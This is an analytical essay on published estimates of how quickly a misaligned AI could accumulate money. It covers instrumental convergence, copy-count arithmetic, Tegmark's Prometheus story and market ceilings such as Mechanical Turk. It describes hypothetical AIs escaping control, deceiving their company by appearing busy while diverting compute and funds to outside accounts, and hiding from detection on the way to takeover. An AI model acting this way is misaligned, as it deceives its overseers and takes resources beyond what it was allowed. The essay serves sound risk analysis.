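# How fast could a misaligned AI amass money? The published estimates and what they assume

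## What an estimate of AI earning speed is made of

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Writers on AI risk have long argued that such a system would try to gather money, and some add that it could go from nothing to a fortune in days or months. If an AI could become rich within weeks, people would have little time to respond before a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humanity as a whole cannot reverse. Banks, police, competitors and AI developers would have many more chances to interrupt an AI that needed ten years to become equally rich.

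### Why an AI would want money, and how soon

The argument that an AI would seek money is older than today's AI systems. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Although this goal has nothing to do with wealth, the robot would seek computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It would rob banks to get them if nothing in its goal counted against that. Omohundro adds that an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from others. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental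 Goals*, call these arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". The arguments are about what an AI would want, and they don't imply any particular rate of earning.

The uses of the money are easier to identify. An AI could spend it on compute (chips, or time on them) to run more copies of itself or train a successor. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) lists buying and renting compute, along with hacking, as ways to get it. He notes that money also pays for human labour, including from people willing to break the law. In the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines human allies renting servers and acquiring property on an AI's behalf. The property would officially belong to the allies, so the authorities might find it very hard to see anything wrong.

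Money has limits as a means to power. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a forum essay, cites Jeff Bezos, who had $4.7 billion in 2000. His rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. An AI that does its own engineering would be less limited in this way than Bezos was, but it would face the same problem with any work that still requires capable and loyal people.

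"Quickly" also needs a definition. In a fast takeover scenario, the AI takes over weeks or months after it begins to act against people. It can use only part of that time to earn money, because it also has to spend the money and wait for suppliers to deliver chips and machines. *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario published in 2025, allows much longer. Its AI is superintelligent by December 2027 and takes over in 2030. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the AI already has the situation under control by the end of 2027 but wants to be very sure of a self-sufficient industrial base before it acts. He added that the authors did not feel strongly about the exact number of years. The pace in that scenario depends on how fast robots and factories are built, so a richer AI would not necessarily have moved sooner.

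### The parts and the formula

Any estimate of how fast an AI could get rich has the following parts, whether or not its author states them:

- starting funds, in money or in compute the AI can already use;
- the number of copies, a copy being one running instance of the model;
- net income per copy, after the cost of the compute it runs on;
- the share of that income the AI reinvests;
- the doubling time, or how long the total takes to become twice as large;
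- the market ceiling, which is the most that one seller can take from a market in a given time, however good its product;
- losses to detection, shutdown or seizure;
- the sum aimed at.

With a constant doubling time d and starting funds W₀, wealth after a time t is

W(t) = W₀ × 2^(t/d)

for as long as no ceiling binds. Going from $1,000 to $1 billion means multiplying by a million, which takes about 20 doublings. The billion is only a round number for the example; how much a takeover would cost is a separate dispute.

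| Doubling time | From $1,000 to $1 billion | From $1 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 6.6 days | 3.3 days |
| 1 week | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1 month | 20 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | 20 years | 10 years |

To grow $1,000 to the full amount in three months, an AI would have to double its money about every four and a half days, without a serious setback or a shortage of customers. Starting funds matter more when growth is slower. In the table, an extra $999,000 at the outset saves about three days at the fastest rate and ten years at the slowest.

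Writers often pick the doubling time as if it were a free choice, but it depends on other items in the list. Suppose an AI spends all its money on compute, and each dollar spent brings back m dollars after a time T. It puts a share s of the profit into the next round and pays the rest out, and in each round it loses a fraction L of what it holds to frozen accounts and shutdowns. Its working funds then grow in each round by the factor

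g = (1 − L) × (1 + s(m − 1))

and, if g is above 1, the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln g. With two dollars back for every dollar spent, full reinvestment and no losses, g is 2 and the money doubles every round. Max Tegmark's story *The Last Invention of Man*, published in Nautilus, gets its eight-hour doubling this way, from customers who pay after about eight hours. Cut the return to $1.10 per dollar and doubling takes more than seven rounds. If the AI then also loses a tenth of its holdings each round, g falls to 0.99 and it slowly goes broke. A thin margin leaves very little room for getting caught.

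The ceiling changes the shape of the curve. Once net income reaches the most the market will yield, call it C per day, further investment in that market earns nothing extra. From that moment, t*, wealth grows along a straight line:

W(t) = W(t*) + C × (t − t*)

If the AI that starts with $1,000 and doubles its money every eight hours can clear at most $10 million a day, its exponential growth ends after about four days, at just under $5 million. Reaching $1 billion takes roughly another hundred days, so the whole climb takes about fifteen times as long as the formula gives without a ceiling. Entering new markets raises C, so the main question becomes how many markets an AI could enter, and how fast.

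### Quantities that are easy to confuse

Income per year (a flow) is different from the amount of money an AI holds at a given time (a stock). If 100,000 copies each clear $10,000 a year, together they earn $1 billion a year, but after the first month they have only about $83 million to spend.

Revenue also differs from profit, and for AI the difference is mostly the cost of compute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127% in a year according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That works out at one doubling every three and a third months, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that growth was slowing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported an operating profit of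 $974 million for the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the third, and attributed the change to $5 billion of short-term compute. A group of AI copies trying to make money could skip a company's spending on research, staff and the training of new models, but it would still have to pay for the chips it runs on unless it stole the use of them.

One agent can grow far faster than a whole economy because it can take business, or simply money, from others, whereas the economy has to produce more. Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's forecast of world growth as 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, rates at which output doubles in 23 and 21 years. This difference limits how long a fast doubling time can last. An AI that kept doubling its money every eight hours would pass $100 trillion, a sum on the scale of gross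 world product (the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year), less than six days after its first billion. No one could sell that much to the existing economy. Growth models in which the economy itself speeds up describe total output and don't settle who owns the proceeds.

### Three starting positions

According to Carlsmith, the amount of money a misaligned AI could control depends on its starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces. Estimates often leave the starting position vague and switch between an AI that has escaped with nothing, an AI working inside a company, and people who use an AI to enrich themselves.

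A rogue AI, one that has escaped to computers that no person responsible for it controls, has the hardest start. It has no funds, no legal identity and only the compute it can steal or rent. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks escape is usually a poor plan, because the leading companies control most of the chips, an AI cannot seize many of the others unnoticed, and the more widely it spreads, the more likely people are to rally against it. He thinks the case for escape is strongest when an AI expects to lose by staying. The forum post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* describes a conflict between hiding, self-improvement and gathering resources. Large training runs would make the AI easier to spot, but an AI that does not improve gains no advantage over its rivals. The need to hide also lowers the market ceiling, because the AI has to stop selling well before demand runs out.

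An AI inside a company starts with access to enormous resources it doesn't own, and it can divert some of them. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might exploit security holes to appear hard at work for the company while using its servers for their own ends and sending money to outside accounts. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue for that third quarter is about $170 million, and an AI that began with $1,000 would need more than 17 of its 20 doublings to reach that amount. An estimate that starts with an AI inside the company can skip those doublings, if such a theft could succeed. Matching the company's compute from outside would be even harder, since Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895.4 billion. Lifland's own scenario relies more on trust than on diversion. Executives, and later officials, hand the AI more and more decisions because it is so useful, until it can direct the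 company and the government without owning anything, so it may not need personal wealth.

People who use an AI to get rich have bank accounts, registered companies and the right to sign contracts. In Tegmark's story, a team of humans runs the AI, keeps it off the internet and collects the money. So the eight-hour doubling, even if one accepts it, applies to people who have an AI and some months of preparation. An escaped AI would have to do the same while posing as a customer, a seller and an account holder. It would, however, be free to sell computer games, a market the team in the story gives up for fear that its AI might escape.

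Some scenarios mix these positions. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative branch of *AI 2027*, follows a growing population of rogue AIs, most of which do nothing but earn money. People launched the majority of these AIs with start-up funds and instructions to generate income, and most of the earners pay into their launchers' accounts. The scenario classes them as rogue because nobody can control them anymore. The growth of such a population is weak evidence about an AI that starts with nothing and that nobody wants to help.

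### Where the figures come from

Several of the best-known numbers come from fiction. Writing a story with numbers in it forces the writer to say what happens next, and the result can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but the individual figures are weak evidence. When AXRP's host asked Lifland whether the particular safety techniques in *AI 2027* mattered, he called them an "existence proof" of something the authors found plausible, and said they were not at all confident in the specifics. He also admitted that they kept a single leading company in the plot after they had begun to doubt it, because a large change would have meant revising the whole scenario. A number in a story may stay in for the same reason. "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a reply by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the general complaint in its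 title. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the reply among the book's critiques.

Back-of-envelope reasoning is better in one way, because a reader can change an input and see how the result changes. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a division that anyone can redo. But he doesn't estimate how much money the copies could make, and writes only that it seems "quite possible" for such a population to amass huge resources quickly. Errors also multiply. If an estimate is the product of five guesses and each is three times too high, the result is 243 times too high. Mistakes about doubling time are worse because they change the exponent. After one week, a sum that doubles every eight hours is 128 times as large as the same starting sum doubling every twelve.

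Economists and AI forecasters use formal growth models to study economies where machines do most of the work. These models make every assumption explicit and guarantee that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. They are only as reliable as their least certain input, which is often how fast factories and robots can build more of themselves. Lifland called robot doubling times "kind of hard to predict exactly".

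Forum posts range from careful analysis to passing remarks, so each should be judged by the reasons it gives. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, raises a good objection, though its author calls it "very much a non-specialist view". The author doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that so many would be of much use outside certain sectors. This is an argument about the market ceiling, and multiplying copies by wages doesn't address it.

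Measurements, such as company accounts and trials in which AI agents try to earn money, deserve the most weight for the systems and conditions they cover. But they go out of date quickly because the agents keep improving, and a trial in which people supply the bank account and starting cash is weak evidence of how an AI would do if it had to find both itself.

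## Many copies earning wages at once

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained the first human-level AI can use the same chips to run many copies. Karnofsky builds on this in his Cold Takes essay. He assumes such an AI arrives around 2036 and can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. It doesn't need to be smarter than that, because in his argument the danger comes from the number of copies.

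### Karnofsky's division

The inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. Karnofsky assumes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the AI and about 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work, or 317 million copies each working for a year. Changing either input tenfold changes the answer tenfold.

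| Operations to train | 10¹³ per second to run | 10¹⁴ per second to run | 10¹⁵ per second to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10³¹ | 32 billion | 3.2 billion | 320 million |

Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that training takes ten times the computation she centrally estimates will be available in 2036. With her central figures for both, the count drops to 3.2 million. That substitution isn't quite fair, because a training run of 10²⁹ operations might not produce a human-level AI at all. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his, but at a later date. The count depends on human-level AI taking a very large amount of computation to train. If a developer trained one with 10²⁸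 operations, the chips used for training would run about 3 million copies at Karnofsky's figure for running each one.

A training run of 10³⁰ operations by 2036 looks possible. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that chip supply would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of copy counts, extended Epoch's model to 2040 and found electricity more limiting than chips. On that projection, the largest possible run passes 10³⁰ operations in 2034.

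The division gives a total amount of work, expressed as a number of copies running "for a year each." The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. The developer's chips could run about 1.2 billion copies if training took 100 days, and about 105 million if it took three years.

Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and to buy or rent more hardware, which "could quickly lead to a 'population' of billions or more". He says they could also research ways to run more copies on the same chips. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a software engineer or a quantitative trader. But he doesn't estimate how fast the copies would earn money, and writes that it is "hard to say" how quickly they could make it by trading in markets.

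### Other counts, and what they count

Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, also estimates the number of copies from training compute, but he measures output in words. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8.4 tokens a second (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step). By this measure, the compute that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could do 3,400 years of thinking. For a model of 2030 he forecasts 1.8 million years (range 400,000 to 10 million), and from this he gets about 1.5 million copies at human speed. The developer might run ten times as many by buying more compute. Cotra's figure is larger, and Steinhardt guesses that the main reason is his own treatment of the exhaustion of human-written text, which limits how much data developers can train on.

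In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden supposes that a developer trains a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the time, about 10²¹ operations per second. Under the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, the model would have about 11 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Running it takes about four operations per parameter for each token, so the same chips would produce 23 million tokens a second, or about 500,000 separate streams at 50 tokens a second each. Finnveden doubts that most work could be divided finely enough to use so many streams well. He also expects the first such AIs to be worse than a human researcher, token for token, and to make up for it in quantity.

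In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. The scenario equates them to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Its background paper, *Compute Forecast*, instead gives 300,000 copies in early 2027, rising to 600,000 by the end of the year. These copies use 6% of the company's compute, since most of the rest goes to training, experiments, synthetic data and customers.

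The number of copies is partly a choice, because the same chips can run more copies if each runs more slowly. The *Compute Forecast* estimates that a thousand of the specialised chips it expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster arrangement produces only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, so counts of copies don't mean much until they are converted to a common speed.

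| Estimate | As published | Equivalent at human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, a model of 2030 | 1.8 million years of work | 1.5 million |
| Finnveden, a quarter of the world's AI chips | 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second | 2.7 million |
| AI 2027, early 2027, 6% of one company's compute | 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second | 8 million |
| The same company, if it used all its compute this way | not given | about 137 million |

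The figure in the last row is within a factor of three of Karnofsky's 317 million, although the published estimate looked a thousand times smaller. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different assumptions about how fast the copies run and how much of the company's compute they get.

A harder disagreement is over how much computing it takes to do one person's work. *Counting AGIs* gives an example in which the number of copies ranges from about 8,000 to 5.9 million. The low figure assumes that the ratio of running to training computation is the same as for GPT-3, and that an AI must produce 13 tokens a second to match a person. The high figure assumes GPT-4's ratio, with only a tenth of the model active at a time, and about one token a second, the speed of human typing. The survey also allows for an AI that needs more tokens than a person to reach the same result. If it needs a thousand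 times as many, the number of useful workers falls a thousandfold.

### How many copies a company could run now

The most careful recent estimate is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), which puts the number at about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch first estimated, from OpenAI's chips and ChatGPT's traffic, that the company's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then used two methods to estimate how many tokens make up a day of human work.

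At 380 words a minute, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI 80 million workers. The other method uses software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had timed people doing. OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, so this method gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The 7 million figure combines the two methods and applies only to tasks that the AI can already do. Epoch warns that OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs, because the models could not do everything those jobs involve.

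Epoch assumed that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the figure at 1.74 million by the end of 2025, which would raise the number of digital workers to about 11 million. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If its capacity also tripled, OpenAI could run around 33 million digital workers by the end of 2026. This extrapolation is rough because newer models may need more or less computing power per task than GPT-5 did.

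Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* reaches a similar answer by a different method. It estimates that one H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can manage. At that rate, half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, running around the clock, would have matched about 7 million people working 40-hour weeks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on the personal site 01.me, estimates 6.8 million for the whole world, based partly on how many digital employees the industry's revenue could pay for. These estimates share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch points out that dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ operations per second, gives only about 100,000 workers.

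Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies is therefore well above the middle estimates for a single company today, though within Epoch's upper bound. Whether that many could run by 2030 would depend mostly on how much computing power each copy needs. The blog Strange Loop Canon estimates from the electricity supply that 40 million AI agents is realistic by then, allowing roughly one H100 for each. If each copy needed only as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, a fully used H100 could run about ten copies, and the same chips would run 400 million.

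### Three hundred million wages

Multiplying Karnofsky's 300 million copies by an assumed wage of $50,000 a year gives a total income of $15 trillion a year. That would be about an eighth of current gross world product, which has grown from about $100 trillion in 2021 to roughly $120 trillion. If each copy earned $200,000, as skilled engineers might, the total would be half of gross world product.

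Actual revenue is far below $15 trillion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of about $175 billion a year for the entire generative AI industry as of June 2026, which the $15 trillion exceeds by a factor of 86. Epoch's 7 million digital workers, all at one company, would bring in $350 billion a year at $50,000 each. That is twice the revenue of the whole industry eight months later.

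A rough calculation suggests that an AI can match a person's volume of output while earning far less than a person's wage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports an estimate that AI providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. If one token in nine is output, the ratio Epoch uses for Google's traffic, and a digital worker produces 240,000 tokens per working day, the world is already running about 200 million digital workers, who each bring in less than $900 a year. The conversion from METR's tasks gives 6 to 60 million workers, each earning between $2,900 and $29,000 a year. Many of these tokens go into free services such as search summaries, so the figures understate what a copy doing paid work might earn.

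Human-level copies would be worth more than current models, but whether they'd be worth $15 trillion a year depends on several things that the multiplication leaves out.

#### Whether anyone would hire them

The forum critic who tried to picture Karnofsky's 2036 scenario in detail asked what a manager at a commodity trading firm would do with a hundred new employees, or a million. Someone would have to write the job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and keep the new staff from getting in one another's way. The critic thought a thousand robot miners might be fairly easy to manage, but a thousand knowledge workers would have to do their tasks in the right order and present a united front to customers and regulators.

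Much of what such workers produce also isn't ready to sell. A new design has to go through prototypes, manufacturing, trials and regulatory approval, which takes ten to fifteen years for a drug. The critic expected the first developer's lead to last between six months and two years, so many of the products would arrive after the lead had ended. Governments might also take the copies for military research, surveillance or a contest over resources, which might not earn a market wage.

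Steinhardt adds a limit on how long an AI can work alone. In 2023 he roughly guessed that a 2030 model would run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. If each of 300 million copies needed ten minutes of human attention a day, supervising them would take more than 6 million people working full time.

The critic also listed reasons why these problems might be smaller than they look. Companies have years to get used to weaker AI, stronger AIs could supervise the others, and scientific research may divide easily into separate pieces. A company with valuable inventions could borrow against them before it had anything to sell. Demand for AI work is also growing faster than supply. Epoch's *compute crunch* article finds that token use is rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold. But this is demand at today's scale and prices,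 from customers who have had several years to find uses for AI, so it is weak evidence that they could take on 300 million additional workers within a year.

#### Whether the wage would hold

When the supply of a kind of labour jumps, its price normally falls. Let N₀ workers earn a wage w₀, and let N copies that do the same work join them. With a constant elasticity of demand ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, the new wage is

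w = w₀ × ((N₀ + N) / N₀)^(−1/ε)

Software engineering is a convenient example because the world has about 30 million software engineers. The example assumes that they earn $50,000 a year and that none leaves the profession.

| Elasticity ε | Wage after 30 million copies join | Wage after 300 million copies join | Yearly income of the 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $12,500 | $410 | $0.12 trillion |
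| 1 | $25,000 | $4,500 | $1.4 trillion |
| 2 | $35,400 | $15,100 | $4.5 trillion |

Copies that can do any remote job would spread across many occupations, so wages in each would fall less steeply than in the right-hand columns. But the example assumes that the copies compete only with people. If other companies can run equally good AI, they will undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of the compute. Epoch AI put the price of an hour's debugging at $50 to $100 from an engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. According to its *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If a copy's price fell at that rate and its skills stayed the same, its wage would drop from $50,000 to under $4,000 in a year. To keep the copy's wage from falling, the developer would need to stay ahead of its rivals or keep them out some other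 way.

The counterargument is that so much extra labour would make the economy larger. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* calculates that automating all remote work would double the size of the economy in the most conservative scenario and multiply it more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which its author considers more likely. On those figures, $15 trillion for the copies is not absurd. But the calculation compares the economy with and without this automation, and doesn't estimate how long the change would take. For an AI that wants money quickly, the price it could charge in the first few months matters more.

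#### Who pays for the chips

Running Karnofsky's copies has a cost even though the developer already has the chips, because those chips could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. At Epoch's $1 to $10 for an hour of human work, a copy that does 2,000 hours a year uses $2,000 to $20,000 of compute. These are prices to customers, so the developer's own cost would be lower. A copy earning $50,000 a year would easily cover this, but one earning $4,500 might lose money.

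AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will spend $40 billion on compute in 2026, when its revenue is $45 billion, and $100 billion in 2027, when its revenue is $140 billion. Even in this scenario, where AI is hugely successful, most of the revenue goes to compute, although part of that compute is used for research and training.

Expanding the population would be harder than starting it, because more copies need more hardware. Epoch expects that a shortage of computing power would drive up the price of the best models. That would raise both the wages of copies that already have chips and the cost of adding new ones. The forum critic suspected that investors would also bid up energy, raw materials and land once they saw human-level AI coming. Copies that rent their own servers would have to pay those prices out of their earnings.

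#### Who keeps the income

The company that runs the copies would receive their wages, except for whatever the AIs managed to divert. Karnofsky could therefore accept most of these objections and reply that the AIs need only a small part of the income.

The reply is strong if there really are hundreds of millions of copies. Suppose that only a third of the 300 million find work, that each earns $10,000 a year, and that half of the total goes to compute. The company is left with $500 billion a year. If the AIs divert 1% of that, they get $5 billion a year and reach their first billion in about ten weeks. Starting from Epoch's 7 million digital workers, the same assumptions give the AIs about $117 million a year, and the first billion takes more than eight years.

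The large number of copies matters to Karnofsky's argument beyond wages, because they also do research and develop weapons. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property safe from shutdown could house a great many of them. The forum critic had doubts about hundreds of millions of workers, but still found a takeover plausible and didn't think it depended on so large a number.

The ten weeks begin only once about 100 million copies are in paid work. By then, people have spent years building the chips and have trained the AI, and customers have found jobs for the copies. If the AIs then become rich quickly, they do so by taking a small share of a very large business that people built.

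## Reinvesting profits until a market is full

Karnofsky's AI copies start with chips and with customers who already have work for them. An AI that lacked both would have to start with a little money and reinvest its profits. The most explicit published figures for this come from a fictional story by Max Tegmark, which Nautilus excerpted from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In the story, a group inside a technology company called the Omega Team runs an AI named Prometheus and collects the money it makes.

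### The Omega Team's figures

The team starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses paid people a few cents at a time for small tasks such as transcribing a recording or labelling a picture. Prometheus writes programs that can do about half of the kinds of task there. The team runs them on computers rented from Amazon and gets back more than $2 for every $1 it spends. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the proceeds on more computing. Soon the tasks begin to run out, and the team can't make more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention.

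Tegmark's arithmetic is right. Money that doubles every eight hours grows by 2^(1/8) − 1, or 9%, an hour, and is eight times as large after a day. But the doubling doesn't last long. The team begins on a Friday evening, and by Sunday it has a day's profit of $1 million to spend. To make that much in three eight-hour rounds, it has to put about $333,000 into each. If it reached that level early on Sunday, after four rounds, it must have started with about $20,000 and multiplied its money by about 16 before the doubling stopped.

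The team next considers computer games. It expects Prometheus to make a hit in a day, using $1 million of computing, and to sell $250 million worth of it in a week. That is almost eight doublings in eight days, or 3% an hour. The benchmark is *Skyrim*, which grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011, though it was the fifth game in an established series. No one could keep up this rate for long. If the team put the $250 million into 250 more games that sold equally well, the second round would bring in $62.5 billion and the third more than $15 trillion, about an eighth of gross world product. The team hopes for only $10 billion, which would take 40 such games. It drops the plan because a game running on customers' computers might let Prometheus escape.

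It sells animated series instead. The website opens a week after Prometheus starts work and charges 49 cents an episode, with the first episode of each series free. Within a month it takes $10 million a day, and after three months more than $100 million. Tegmark gives few figures in between, but if revenue grew smoothly, then t days after the opening it was

R(t) = $10 million × 10^((t − 30)/60) per day

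On this curve, revenue doubles every 18 days and totals about $2.3 billion between day 30 and day 90. The first month adds almost $0.2 billion, for a total of roughly $2.5 billion. Cumulative revenue reaches $1 billion after about ten weeks. These figures are gross revenue, before the team pays for advertising, staff and computing. The final rate is about $36 billion a year, near 0.03% of gross world product.

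At 49 cents an episode, revenue of $100 million a day requires 204 million paid episodes a day. Prometheus can make episodes very cheaply, but the revenue depends on how quickly people hear about the site, like it and pay. Tegmark has the audience grow through advertising, press coverage and word of mouth, but offers no evidence that it could grow so fast. This growth is the most important assumption in the story, since almost all of the $2.5 billion depends on it.

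### Why the ceiling matters more than the doubling time

The table gives the number of days an AI would need to accumulate $1 billion if it started with $1,000 and reinvested all its profits until they reached the market ceiling.

| Doubling time | Ceiling of $1 million a day | $10 million a day | $100 million a day | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,002 | 104 | 15 | 7 |
| 1 day | 1,009 | 112 | 26 | 20 |
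| 1 week | 1,083 | 206 | 140 | 140 |

At the $1 million a day that the Omega Team makes from Mechanical Turk, an AI takes about 1,000 days to make $1 billion, however fast it grows at first. An AI that doubles its money once a week, rather than three times a day, gets there only 81 days later. Raising the ceiling to $10 million a day gets the faster AI there about 900 days sooner. The doubling time makes a large difference only in the last two columns, where the market is so large that the AI's daily profit is still growing for much of the time it takes to reach $1 billion.

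How much an AI's customers would spend therefore matters more than whether the AI could double its money in eight hours. Researchers have published estimates of customer spending on Mechanical Turk.

### How much money passed through Mechanical Turk

Tegmark describes the $1 million a day as profit. If the team gets back $2 for every $1 it spends, it would need to collect about $2 million a day from customers to make that profit.

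The earliest measurements are far lower. For *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace*, Ipeirotis recorded the tasks on the site every hour from January 2009 to April 2010. On the median day, customers posted tasks worth $1,040 and workers completed tasks worth $1,155. His method missed tasks that were posted and completed within the hour, and it counted a task once even if the customer wanted several people to do it, so he considered his totals accurate only to within a factor of ten. Ten times the larger figure is still under $12,000 a day.

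The market had grown by 2013. A study of online outsourcing published by the Rockefeller Foundation (2015) estimated that Mechanical Turk and its main rival, CrowdFlower, together handled about $120 million a year. Amazon didn't publish its revenue, so the study estimated it using another of Ipeirotis's methods and assumed, from interviews, that CrowdFlower was the same size. Mechanical Turk's half would be $60 million a year, or about $164,000 a day, including Amazon's own share. The Omega Team would have to collect twelve times as much. The same study estimated the world market for such small tasks at about $150 million a year and forecast $400 million for 2016, or $1.1 million a day, which is about half of what the team needs from Mechanical Turk alone.

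Tegmark's ceiling is probably too high by a factor of ten or more. Prometheus can do half of the kinds of task on Mechanical Turk. If the team therefore took half of Mechanical Turk's 2013 business and spent half of the proceeds on computing, it would make a profit of about $41,000 a day. At that rate, it would take 67 years to make the first $1 billion.

Workers' pay also shows how large the gap is. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks for *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. At that wage, collecting $2 million a day would mean doing a million hours of typical human work daily, as much as 125,000 people working eight hours each. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* reported an average of 1,278 active customers a day in 2015. Each would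 have had to pay the team more than $1,500 a day, but the largest customer in Ipeirotis's data posted work worth about $59,000 in sixteen months, or roughly $120 a day.

The income would also be hard to hide. The team has prepared "thousands" of accounts in the names of fictitious people. With 5,000 accounts, each would receive $400 a day, whereas a real worker earning Hara's median wage would make $48 by working 24 hours a day. The Rockefeller Foundation's study also found that Amazon had tightened its identity requirements in 2012, which workers and academics in India described as a major obstacle to new registrations. The team also started at a bad time, since Ipeirotis found that customers posted much less work at weekends and usually the most on Tuesdays.

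More workers wouldn't have made the market much bigger. The study's interviewees wanted more work than they could find, and the number of workers was growing almost twice as fast as demand. If an AI had added a hundred thousand copies of itself, they would mostly have taken work from people who already had too little.

A lower ceiling on daily profit would be a nuisance for the Omega Team. Its first animated film uses up most of one day's $1 million profit, and at $41,000 a day the team would have to save for more than three weeks to make it. A rogue AI would have to wait until it had saved the money, but the team's members could ask their company's chief financial officer for it, an awkward request that they avoid in the story.

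This market no longer exists. After assessing the service, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close on 30 September 2026, and TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* linked the closure to AI changing the work that people did there. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the site for years, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that its tasks included AI training. The Omega Team's profit depends on having a capable AI while its customers still pay human prices, so if an AI arrives among many slightly weaker ones, the most it can earn should be lower in markets where AI is already good.

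### The estimate for high-frequency trading

A sceptic could object that Mechanical Turk was always a tiny market and that an AI would choose a more lucrative one. Finance is the usual suggestion, and one of the few numerical estimates of the most an AI could make there comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In 2014, Katja Grace posted a *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* on behalf of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer could gain control of substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years.

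One sceptical commenter considered whether the AI could make its money from high-frequency trading, in which computers react to price changes within fractions of a second. The commenter pointed out that the field is competitive and the AI would have to pay for radio transmitters and space close to the exchanges. Even with the entire market to itself, it would make only "a billion or two a year", or about 0.001% of gross world product.

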